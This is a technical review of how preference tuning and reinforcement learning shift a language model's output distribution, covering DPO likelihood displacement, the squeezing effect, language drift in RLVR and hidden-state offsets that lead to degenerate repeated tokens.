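Suppose two outcomes earn a reward of 1 and a third earns 0, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The average reward is 0.8, so both good outcomes have an advantage of 0.2. Multiplying this advantage by each outcome's probability gives an update of 0.10 for the first and 0.06 for the second. The more common outcome therefore gains more probability even though both earn the same reward, and as the gap between them grows, so does its share of the next update.

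Collapse depends on the rewards and the training objective, although Sinha and colleagues call it inevitable. If every outcome earned the same reward, all the advantages would be zero and the probabilities would not change. The drift also slows as the bad outcome disappears, because the average reward approaches 1 and the advantages shrink. Adding a KL penalty changes the objective and pulls the trained model back towards the reference model, although Sinha and colleagues write that the equation holds regardless of KL regularisation. They later accept that the penalty opposes collapse if developers tune it carefully.

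One proposed remedy divides each outcome's reward by the outcome's probability, estimated from how often it appears in a group of samples. An idealised learner then settles on probabilities proportional to reward. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, GRPO concentrated on one of them, while the corrected version found all four. For language models, the method needs a rule for when two responses have the same outcome. Numerical answers are easy to compare, but if every essay in a group counts as unique, the correction multiplies all the rewards by the same number and has no effect.

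### Rewards that check only the final answer

Much of this recent theory concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the stage that follows preference tuning in Olmo 3. RLVR can use the same KL-penalised objective as preference tuning, but it involves no preference labels and usually no learned reward model, and some developers drop the KL penalty. RLVR results therefore show what reward optimisation can do to a distribution, but they are not direct evidence about preference tuning.

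RLVR can leave much of a response without any direct supervision. Suppose a prompt asks for the total cost of three notebooks at $4 and two pens at $2. A model could write out the two multiplications and the sum, or it could write a string of unrelated words, and then answer 16. A reward that checks only the final answer is 1 in both cases. Formally, for a reasoning text $z$ and an answer $y$, the reward depends only on

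$$\pi(y\mid x) = \sum_z \pi(y\mid x,z)\,\pi(z\mid x)$$

and many different distributions over $z$ give the same sum.

In their October 2026 preprint *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller turn this observation into theorems. They define language drift as the average of $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\pi)$ over prompts, where $P$ is a fixed but unknown distribution of human reasoning and answers. They assume that texts have a limited length and that both people and models give every possible text nonzero probability. They define an RLVR run as any series of checkpoints whose expected reward never falls, and an SFT run as any series whose loss on the training distribution never rises.

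Under these assumptions, RLVR allows the divergence to grow without limit while the reward stays the same. A series of checkpoints can move probability from a readable line of reasoning to gibberish that leads to the same answer, until the probability of the readable reasoning is arbitrarily close to zero.

SFT limits how far a training text's log-probability can fall because its loss covers the reasoning as well as the answer. For a single prompt, the loss is a sum of non-negative terms, one for each text, so no term can exceed the loss at the start of training. If a text makes up 1% of the training distribution and the starting loss is 100 nats, its log-probability cannot fall below −10,000 nats. This bound is so loose that a model could become useless long before reaching it.

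Both theorems describe the worst possible run rather than a typical one, and Sullivan and Koller stress that RLVR permits drift but does not necessarily cause it. Their measure can also grow without limit while the model's output stays readable, because it does so if the model gives even one text that people might write a probability approaching zero.

Sullivan and Koller's third theorem states that limiting drift also limits the highest achievable reward. The best policy gives one answer with certainty, which alone makes the divergence infinite, however clear the reasoning. The theorem doesn't show how much reward developers would lose by keeping the reasoning readable. Sullivan and Koller cite one practical example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose reasoning mixed languages. A penalty on mixing made the reasoning more readable but the model somewhat less accurate.

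Sullivan and Koller trained three base models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, with five RLVR runs and five SFT runs for each. They could not measure drift directly, so they used legibility as a substitute. They gave three small instruction-tuned models part of each reasoning text, without the question, and had them predict the answer it was leading to. The table shows accuracy after training and the difference in legibility, where a negative number means that the RLVR text was harder to follow.

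| Model | RLVR accuracy | SFT accuracy | Legibility difference | Difference at similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.01 |

Sullivan and Koller explain the Qwen exception by noting that the base model already produced a correct answer on about 61% of the problems, counting either its first or its last answer, and often only needed to learn to stop afterwards. Llama and Gemma had to learn something new, and their language drifted as they did. This hypothesis is reasonable, but the evidence for it is limited to three small models and one dataset. The drift was also much milder than distribution collapse. Sullivan and Koller exclude failures such as endless repetition of one token, so their findings don't explain those.

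### Whether models stay close in practice

Most of the arguments above concern where training would eventually lead or how far it could go. Developers usually stop much earlier, when the loss of diversity may still be small. For example, the Olmo 3 line that skipped SFT and DPO lost little diversity.

On-policy training, in which the model learns from responses it has just generated, may also limit the damage. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that such training favours solutions close to the original model even without a KL penalty. A response the model almost never produces can rarely earn a reward, so training mostly changes the probabilities of responses the model already produces. SFT, by contrast, can pull the model towards any text in the dataset.

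The experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, science questions and tool use, with either SFT or GRPO. The GRPO runs used a reward for success and no explicit KL penalty. As GRPO improved the model on each new task, its scores on unrelated benchmarks barely changed, while SFT reached similar gains only by losing older abilities. In maths, even small gains from SFT came with a sharp drop on the unrelated benchmarks.

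The best predictor of this forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and tuned models on the new task. It accounted for 71% of the variation in the language model experiments and 96% in a small image-classification test. In that test, SFT on correct labels calculated to keep the model closest to its starting point caused even less forgetting than RL. On-policy training seems to help because it keeps the divergence small, and other methods that do so could work just as well.

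This is good evidence that on-policy RL can preserve a model's other abilities, but benchmark scores are a poor measure of variety. A model could keep all its old skills and still give only one answer to the prompts it was trained on. The runs that learned to output a single number were also on-policy and had a KL penalty. The protection also depends on the model generating its own training data, so it doesn't extend to DPO on a fixed set of preference pairs, where training can lower the probability of responses the model would never have written.

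## How pairwise losses take probability from both responses

The DPO loss can fall while both the chosen and rejected responses become less likely. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 40%, the rejected one 10% and all other responses together 50%. Training could change these probabilities in two very different ways and reach the same loss.

| | Reference model | If the chosen response rises | If both responses fall |
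|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | 40% | 80% | 4% |
| Rejected response | 10% | 2% | 0.1% |
| All other responses | 50% | 18% | 95.9% |
| Gap in nats | 0 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| DPO loss at β = 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Either way, the chosen response ends up 40 times as likely as the rejected one. But if both fall, almost all the probability goes to responses outside the pair. The loss is the same whether those responses are good paraphrases of the chosen one or gibberish.

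In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. The log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses both fell, and those of rejected responses fell faster. Training usually lasts far fewer epochs, so this result is better evidence of what DPO can do than of what happens in a typical run.

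### The DPO gradient

Write $m$ for the gap $g(y_w) - g(y_l)$. The loss on one pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$, and its derivative with respect to $m$ is $-\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$. The reference model is frozen, so only the tuned model's log-probabilities contribute to the gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

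Training moves the parameters against the gradient, which pushes the chosen log-probability up and the rejected one down with equal weight. The sigmoid shrinks these updates as the gap grows. It starts at 0.5, and with β = 0.1 it falls to 0.12 at a gap of 20 nats and 0.007 at 50 nats.

Equal weights on the log-probabilities do not mean equal weights on the probabilities. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, differentiate the loss with respect to the two probabilities and find that

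$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}}{\partial\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)} \bigg/ \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}}{\partial\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)} = -\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}$$

If the chosen response has a probability of 40% and the rejected one 0.1%, the DPO loss is 400 times as sensitive to a change in the rejected probability as to an equal change in the chosen one. As the rejected probability approaches zero, the derivative of the loss with respect to it grows without limit (for β below 1), and the derivative with respect to the chosen probability approaches zero. Yan and colleagues conclude that DPO degenerates into suppressing rejected responses.

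This somewhat overstates the imbalance, because training changes probabilities only through the model's parameters. When a response is very unlikely, a given change in the parameters moves its probability very little, which cancels the huge derivative. An asymmetry does remain in the logits. Raising or lowering the log-probability of a token with probability $p$ moves its logit at a rate proportional to $1-p$, so the push is strongest on the least likely tokens. A chosen token at 95% gets an upward push of 0.05, while a rejected token at 0.1% gets a downward push of 0.999.

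A preferred response with a probability of 40% can gain at most 0.92 nats of log-probability before it reaches certainty, but a rejected response can lose log-probability without limit. Most of a wide gap between them therefore has to come from lowering the probability of the rejected response.

Yan and colleagues observed this over 500 epochs in a toy network with four prompts and ten possible responses. At first, the probability of the chosen responses rose and that of the rejected ones fell. Later, the chosen responses also lost probability, which went to two responses that never appeared in the preference data. The researchers designed the toy network to exaggerate the effect, which is milder in real language models.

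The chosen response can lose probability because a model computes its logits from shared parameters, so an update that changes one token's logit also changes others. For a pair of single-token responses to one prompt, DPO's gradient raises the chosen token's logit, lowers the rejected token's by the same amount and leaves all other logits alone. If the model could adjust each logit independently, the chosen token would always gain probability.

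### Likelihood displacement

Razin and colleagues tested this simple case. They first used supervised fine-tuning to train OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B for one epoch on prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They then ran DPO on a single prompt with one-token responses. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

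| Model | Preferred token | Rejected token | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 85% to 1% | Mainly forms of "Yes" and "No" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 65% to 44% | "yes", "Yeah" and forms of "No" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 99% to 3% | Other forms of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 98% to 39% | "Maybe", "No", "Never" and forms of "Sure" |

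Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the probability goes to responses about as good as the preferred one, such as "yes" instead of "Yes". They call it catastrophic if the probability goes to much worse responses, such as "Yes" when the model should say "No". Earlier researchers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, long responses, large datasets or the initial fine-tuning. None of these factors is necessary, because Razin and colleagues observed displacement when training on one prompt with one-token responses, and base models without the initial fine-tuning gave similar results.

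Each token's logit is the inner product of its unembedding vector, $W_v$, and the model's hidden state, $h$. For a single-token pair, DPO moves the hidden state in the direction $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$, which raises the logit of any token whose vector points the same way.

An invented example with one dimension shows how this can favour the wrong answer. "Never" is at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1, so the direction from "Never" to "No" is also the direction towards "Yes". The model starts with probabilities of 15%, 80% and 5% for the three words. If training moves the hidden state two units in that direction, "Never" falls to 0.6% and "No" to 22.5%, while "Yes" rises to 76.9%. The loss improves because "No" is now 39 times as likely as "Never", up from about 5 times.

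For longer responses, Razin and colleagues add up the model's hidden states over all the tokens of each response. With $H_w$ and $H_l$ as the sums for the chosen and rejected responses, their centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

A high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly, which should make the chosen one's probability fall further. To test this, the researchers took five subsets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs at different points in the score ranking and trained a model on each. Ranking the subsets by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by how far the probability of the chosen responses fell. In the lowest-scoring subsets, that probability rose. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other nor the similarity of the final hidden states predicted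 displacement. The theory unrealistically treats hidden states as freely trainable parameters, so this agreement with real models is considerable evidence for it.

Displacement can also weaken safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, using pairs of responses that each model had generated itself. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Training the models to prefer one refusal over another made them more likely to comply. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on test prompts. This is not distribution collapse, since a model can comply with a harmful request in fluent text.

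### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) explains why running DPO for too long on responses from other sources makes even the desired responses less likely. The mechanism, which the paper calls the squeezing effect, appears even in a softmax over four tokens. When training pushes down a token with probability $p$, its logit falls at a rate of $1-p$. Every other token's logit rises at a rate equal to that token's own probability, so the most likely of them gets the largest boost.

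The table shows one large step, which changes each logit by twice these rates.

| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 76.5% | 30.5% |
| B | 25% | 15.8% | 46.7% |
| C | 14.9% | 7.7% | 22.7% |
| D | 0.1% | 0.005% | 0.11% |

Pushing down D, which had a probability of only 0.1%, raised A by more than 16 percentage points, almost all of which came from B and C. Pushing down A, which was already likely, instead spread its probability over the alternatives.

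If B were the chosen token in the same position, pushing B up would cancel the side effects of pushing D down. But longer responses soon diverge, and the model then predicts their tokens from different preceding text. After that point, nothing offsets the downward push at the rejected response's positions, and the effect can spread to other text through the shared parameters.

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the same simplified model, with fixed inputs to a softmax, and reports that several of the simplified model's effects also appear in real fine-tuning. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images and text, traces squeezing to rejected responses that the model already finds very unlikely. The sigmoid factor in the loss is often too weak to suppress the gradient from these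 easy examples.

Squeezing could plausibly make a model repeat itself, because it raises the probability of whichever token is already most likely. It doesn't explain why that token would be something like "textt", which was presumably almost never the most likely token in the untuned Llama-2-7B. Something else must first have made "textt" likely, and Li and colleagues point to the shift in hidden states.

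### Why the gap can grow without limit

Under the Bradley–Terry model, if a fraction $p$ of labellers prefer the chosen response, the difference in reward between the chosen and rejected responses is $\log(p/(1-p))$. This is 1.10 if 75% of labellers agree and 4.60 if 99% do. DPO minimises its loss when the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities, each measured relative to the reference model, equals that difference divided by β. At β = 0.1, the gap is 11 nats for 75% agreement and 46 nats for 99%. If all labellers agree, no finite gap minimises the loss.

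When a pair's labels disagree, the best gap is finite, but most pairs in preference data have only one label. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, analyse a dataset in which every response appears in only one pair and has its own adjustable parameter. They prove that the gap then tends to infinity for any positive β. Some of the policies that minimise the loss move nearly all probability to responses outside the data and leave the chosen responses with almost none. β affects how quickly training approaches such a policy, but not whether the policy minimises the loss.

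This result describes the end of training, and developers usually stop long before that. Real models also share parameters across responses, although Fisch and colleagues argue that models with billions of parameters and few labels per pair come close to their scenario. They propose training a separate reward model and making DPO's gap match the difference between that model's scores for the two responses, which gives each pair a finite target. This method performed about as well as DPO on unbiased preference data and significantly better when the data were biased.

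### Training on rejected examples alone

Machine unlearning aims to make a model forget part of its training data, such as private information. The simplest method, gradient ascent, maximises the usual training loss on that data. It uses no chosen responses, so it shows what happens when a model receives only the signal to lower probabilities.

In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested this on Llama-2-7B-chat. They first trained the model on invented biographies of 200 authors, then tried to make it forget some of them. Gradient ascent worked briefly, but then the model's general abilities dropped to zero and it produced gibberish, which the researchers call catastrophic collapse.

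Their alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), keeps only the rejected half of the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(-\beta\,g(y))\big]$$

Its gradient is the gradient-ascent one multiplied by a weight that shrinks as the model forgets:

$$W(y) = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^\beta}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^\beta + \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^\beta}$$

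At β = 0.1, NPO's weight on an example starts at 1, falls to 0.24 once the example has lost 20 nats of log-probability, and reaches 0.013 at 50 nats. Gradient ascent keeps the weight at 1 throughout. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

Zhang and colleagues prove how fast each method moves the parameters away from their starting point in a simple logistic regression. After $t$ steps, the distance grows as

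$$\text{gradient ascent: } \propto t, \qquad \text{NPO: } \propto \log(1 + ct)$$

for some positive constant $c$. Once training is well under way, ten times as many steps take gradient ascent ten times as far, while NPO moves only a fixed distance further. NPO never stops moving entirely, so it delays collapse and does not rule it out. The proof also requires nearly independent training examples and covers only two possible labels.

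The experiments on Llama support the same conclusion, since NPO with an added loss on the data to be kept could forget half or more of the biographies and still answer other questions fluently. These results are strong evidence that pushing probability down can cause collapse by itself, and that using a reference model to limit the push makes a large difference. DPO has the same kind of limit and also pushes the preferred response's probability up, which may be why it usually damages a model much less than gradient ascent does.

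### Is falling likelihood a problem?

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) measured how far preference tuning could go before quality declined. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β and three pairwise losses: DPO; IPO, which aims for a fixed gap; and SLiC, which stops widening the gap once it is large enough. They used GPT-4 to compare the summaries with human-written ones.

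The win rate generally rose and then fell as the models moved further from the reference. In the runs with the weakest constraints, it often peaked after only a quarter of the data. IPO was less prone to this decline, and the smallest model suffered the most. The researchers fitted the curves with a formula that earlier work had used for RLHF:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

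Here $R$ is the win rate and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The formula fitted well, but so did a simple quadratic in $d$, so there is little reason to treat its exact form as a general law. For DPO and SLiC, a model's accuracy at ranking held-out pairs was almost unrelated to the quality of its summaries.

The same study contains the best defence of falling likelihoods. Developers often train the reference model on the chosen responses first, so those responses resemble samples from it. This gives

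$$\mathbb{E}\big[g(y_w)\big] \approx -\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

The average $g(y_w)$ must therefore fall below zero as soon as the tuned model differs from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues found that the win rate first rose and later declined as the size of this fall increased. They conclude that some loss of likelihood is necessary for improvement under the usual training procedure.

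This is convincing for moderate changes. A model can move probability from the exact wording of a chosen response to better answers, and Razin and colleagues accept that displacement is often benign in general instruction tuning. The downward push may even be useful. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates DPO's upward and downward pushes and finds that, later in training, the downward one shapes the model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, which it suggests may help DPO generalise better than supervised fine-tuning.

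However, the argument depends on the size of the fall. If a 200-token response loses 20 nats in total, its perplexity rises by only about 10%. The collapsing runs described earlier lost at least 15 nats on every token. Both count as likelihood displacement, but the approximation above gives no reason to think the larger loss is harmless. The approximation also doesn't apply if the chosen responses are unlike anything the reference model would write.

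Averages can also obscure which tokens are most affected. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that displacement is concentrated on outlier tokens. It attributes this to DPO's implicit reward, which is not properly normalised over responses outside the data, and proposes a regulariser that mainly corrects very unlikely tokens.

### Remedies as tests of the explanation

If unlikely rejected responses cause much of the problem, training on the model's own responses should help, because the model already gives them a reasonable probability. Yan and colleagues tested this on maths problems with two Baichuan2 models. For responses not written by the model being trained, they used the dataset's solutions as chosen responses and a weaker Qwen model's answers as rejected ones. The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-4 gave full marks.

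| Training pairs | 13B model | 33B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 32.2 | 44.5 |
| Both responses from the model itself | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Outside chosen, own rejected | 32.9 | 44.2 |
| Own chosen, outside rejected | 28.3 | 44.5 |
| Both from outside | 26.8 | 46.6 |

The 13B results fit the squeezing account well, since accuracy fell only when the rejected responses came from outside the model. The 33B results fit less well, because pairs from outside still improved the model. Both models did best when trained on their own responses, and the log-probabilities of the rejected responses also fell most slowly in that case. However, on-policy data doesn't fully protect a model. The models that lost their refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiment had also trained on their own responses, which were too similar to each other.

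Filtering out similar pairs addresses that problem. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of safety pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, refusal rates rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well. Training on less data is unlikely to explain the rise, given the earlier comparison of equal-sized subsets.

More recent work questions whether developers should discard difficult pairs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) keeps them and uses a curriculum that orders training by difficulty. On Llama-3-8B trained with UltraFeedback, this method, MixDPO, outperformed the loss-based remedies for displacement described below. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also argues that ambiguous pairs contain useful information, even if a margin-based loss is the wrong way to extract it. Both papers are compatible with Razin and colleagues'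 explanation, which concerns what DPO does with pairs of similar responses, not whether those pairs are useful.

Another option is to replace the KL divergence with one that penalises large departures more heavily, such as chi-squared:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} - 1\right)^2$$

With half of this as the penalty, a response's implicit reward is $\beta(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} - 1)$ instead of DPO's $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Reducing a rejected response's probability to zero adds at most β to the margin, so a large margin requires the chosen response's probability to rise. In the example that opened this section, both outcomes have the same margin under DPO. Under chi-squared, the margin is 1.8β if the chosen response's probability rises and only 0.09β if both probabilities fall.

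The best policy under a pure chi-squared penalty can give some responses a probability of exactly zero, which breaks the algebra behind DPO. Adding a KL term restores the algebra and still favours the better outcome, by 4.10β to 2.39β. Probability ratios for long responses are also hard to handle, since they grow exponentially with the change in log-probability. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) studies when a loss based on the wider family of divergences that includes KL and chi-squared is both tractable and stable. A better loss would still act through shared hidden states, which could lower the probabilities of similar responses together.

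The most direct remedy is to reward the chosen response's likelihood explicitly. Developers can add $-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ to the DPO loss, where α sets the strength of the new term. The upward push on the chosen log-probability then has a weight of $\beta\sigma(-\beta m) + \alpha$. With the common settings β = 0.1 and α = 1, the added term outweighs DPO's own push by at least ten to one, and its share grows as the gap widens. DPO-Positive is more selective. It subtracts a penalty from the margin only when the chosen response has become less likely than under the reference model:

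$$\beta m - \lambda\max\big(0,\,-\beta\,g(y_w)\big)$$

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. Cho and colleagues propose a third method, Bounded DPO, which replaces the tuned model's probability for the rejected response with a mixture of the tuned and reference models' probabilities. When the two models have equal weight in the mixture, suppressing the rejected response further soon does little to reduce the loss. For a single pair, they prove that the chosen response can't fall below half its original probability as long as the loss never rises.

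All three methods made chosen responses more likely in the 100-epoch Qwen experiment. The likelihood term raised their probability too much, pushing it towards 1 and moving the model far from the reference, while the other two methods kept the model close to the reference. Cho and colleagues then compared the methods on IFEval and GSM8K after more ordinary training.

| Method | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
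|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO with likelihood term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| Bounded DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

The small gains support the view that ordinary displacement does limited harm to general performance, though each result comes from a single run. Displacement mattered far more in the safety experiment, where a likelihood term prevented the drop in refusals, although filtering raised refusal rates further. But keeping the chosen response likely may not be enough to prevent collapse, because a likelihood term did not stop the shift in hidden states in some of Li and colleagues' runs.

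## Leaving the pretrained manifold: evidence from hidden states

Pairwise losses can lower the probability of both responses in a pair, but this alone doesn't explain why a model repeats "textt". People often describe such a model as having left the pretrained manifold, the region typical of the base model. The phrase can refer to the model's text, hidden states or weights, and any of these can change a lot while another barely changes.

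### What "off the manifold" could mean

Departure from the pretrained manifold is easiest to check in text. If the base model assigns a low log-probability to the tuned model's samples, they are unusual relative to the base model's distribution. The strings of unrelated words that SimPO produced were off the manifold in this sense.

In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) define an activation manifold as a low-dimensional set, at a given layer, near which hidden states lie when the model handles its input well. They assume that the rest of the network decodes a state less reliably the further it lies from this set. To test the consequences, they pushed two instruction-tuned models towards a target concept, using steering vectors (fixed vectors added to the hidden states) or changes to the weights. Stronger pushes made the concept more likely up to a point, but made coherent,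 on-task answers less likely. This fits the assumption, though the experiment did not measure how far any state was from the manifold.

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, came closer to measuring it. They trained a diffusion model on one billion hidden states from a Llama model reading web text, to learn what typical states look like. Moving steered states back towards this distribution made the output more fluent for the same amount of steering. The diffusion model also worked on the instruction-tuned version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Replacing hidden states with its reconstructions raised the base model's loss by 0.05 and the tuned model's by 0.09, which suggests that ordinary post-training keeps most hidden states close to the distribution the diffusion model learned.

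Distance in weights is easy to compute but is a weak guide to behaviour. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that DPO made GPT-2 less toxic although every parameter kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original value. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares a model that finished pretraining on web text with one that finished on safety-related text. DPO changed the weights of both by about 0.17% per layer and shifted their hidden states by similar amounts, but it eroded refusals more in the web-text model.

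Shenfeld and colleagues tested how well several measures of distance predicted forgetting in their small image classifier. Changes in the weights accounted for 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting and changes in hidden states for 52% to 55%, compared with 96% for KL divergence. These results are a good reason not to infer damage from changes in weights or hidden states alone, although forgetting is not the same as collapse.

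Text may stay coherent when hidden states move because later layers correct the disturbance. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes this and finds that natural hidden states sit in distinct regions that attract nearby states. However, no later layer can correct a shift in the final hidden state, because the output layer converts that state directly into logits. Li and colleagues found a shift in this final state and blame it for collapse.

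### How common and how severe the collapse was

Fourteen of the 17 models that Li and colleagues tuned on the driving data collapsed. Six collapsed within the standard three passes over the 5,383 lists, three more by nine passes, and the other five by eighteen, which is far more repetition than preference tuning normally involves.

Llama-2-7B, one of the six, had 99.5% ranking accuracy, yet 89% of the probability that tuning removed from the base model's predictions went to "textt". The average log-probability per token of chosen responses fell by 10.97 nats, which means their perplexity rose about 58,000-fold. The table shows the same conversion for other models.

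| Model | Passes over the data | Change for chosen responses (nats per token) | Perplexity multiplies by about | Dominant output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3 | −10.97 | 58,000 | "textt" |
| Mistral-7B | 3 | −17.51 | 40 million | Asterisks between slashes |
| OLMo-3-7B | 9 | −6.83 | 930 | Quotation mark and line breaks |
| OLMo-2-7B | 18 | −2.90 | 18 | "contador" |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3 | +0.62 | 0.54 | Forms of "crash" |

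These factors apply to responses from the preference data, not to ordinary English, and they depend heavily on which responses the model scores. On a set of held-out lists, the log-probability of Llama-2-7B's chosen responses fell by about 21 nats per token, which multiplies perplexity by 1.3 billion. A model can also collapse without any rise in this measure, as Gemma did when perplexity on its chosen responses nearly halved.

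### A shift shared by every token

To find out what had changed inside the models, the researchers gave the tuned and base models the same responses and compared their final hidden states at each token position $t$. They split the difference into two parts:

$$h_t - h_t^{\mathrm{base}} = \bar b + r_t$$

Here $\bar b$, which the paper calls the common-mode offset, is the average difference over all positions and responses, and $r_t$ is what remains at position $t$.

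The average offset matters only if the individual differences resemble it, and they did. Offsets calculated separately for each of 900 rejected responses had a median cosine similarity above 0.97 with the overall average in all six runs measured. The offsets for chosen and rejected responses also pointed in nearly the same direction, with similarities of 0.83 to 0.996. Tuning therefore added much the same vector to the model's hidden states regardless of the prompt or whether the response was chosen or rejected.

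Supervised fine-tuning can also cause such a shift. Training Llama-2-7B on the chosen driving responses alone produced an offset of length 56, compared with 92 in the collapsed run. But it raised no token's logit by more than 3.4, and no token came to dominate.

### Why a ranking loss barely constrains the offset

A ranking loss stays the same when all scores fall equally. A shared shift in hidden states doesn't lower them by exactly the same amount, but it can come close. Adding a vector $\delta$ to a hidden state changes the log-probability of the actual next token $y$ by

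$$\langle W_y,\delta\rangle - \log\sum_v p(v)\exp\langle W_v,\delta\rangle$$

where $W_v$ is the output layer's vector for token $v$ and $p(v)$ is the token's probability before the shift. The first term is the change in the token's own logit. The second is the same for every possible next token at that position.

Suppose the shift adds 50 to the logit of one odd token, whose log-probability was −20, and leaves all other logits unchanged. The second term is then about 30, so the log-probability of every other token falls by about 30 nats. If the odd token was equally unlikely throughout both responses, both scores fall by the same amount and the margin does not change.

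For small shifts, Li and colleagues prove that the loss constrains the offset $\delta$ along only one direction, which depends on how the chosen and rejected scores respond to the hidden states. Hidden states in Llama-2-7B have 4,096 dimensions, so the loss leaves the other 4,095 unconstrained. In the four collapsing runs they checked, the offset had a cosine similarity of at most 0.16 with the constrained direction. Random shifts of the same length lowered the scores by only 0.3 to 2.2 nats per token, compared with 15 to 65 for the offset, so the offset's direction matters as well as its size.

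Weak constraints allow the offset to grow but don't explain what drives the growth. The researchers propose that raising the probability of one unlikely token lowers the scores of rejected responses, which reduces the loss. Chosen responses shift too, because the model uses the same parameters for them.

### How one token takes over

The logit of token $v$ is the inner product of $W_v$ and the hidden state, so adding $\bar b$ to the hidden state adds the same amount, $\langle W_v,\bar b\rangle$, to that logit at every position. The token with the largest $\langle W_v,\bar b\rangle$ gets the largest boost.

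Whether that token takes over depends on how strongly the base model favoured something else. Let $m_t$ be the gap between the logits of the base model's top token and the candidate at position $t$, and let $g_t$ be how much the offset raises the candidate relative to that top token. The dose is

$$D_t = \frac{g_t}{m_t}$$

and the candidate overtakes the top token when $D_t$ exceeds 1. Suppose the base model favours "brake" over "textt" by 12 nats and the offset gives "textt" an advantage of 20. The dose is 1.67 and "textt" becomes about 3,000 times as likely as "brake". At a position where the gap is 25 nats, the dose is 0.8 and the original token stays ahead.

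This condition follows from arithmetic if the offset is the only change, but trained models also have the residuals $r_t$. The researchers therefore checked it in 510 snapshots from ten collapsing models. No snapshot with a median dose below 1 had the eventual dominant token as the top choice at most positions. But a median dose above 1 did not guarantee collapse. In Llama-3.2-3B, the median dose for the ordinary token "e" reached 2.75, yet "e" was the top choice at only 29% of positions and the samples stayed fluent.

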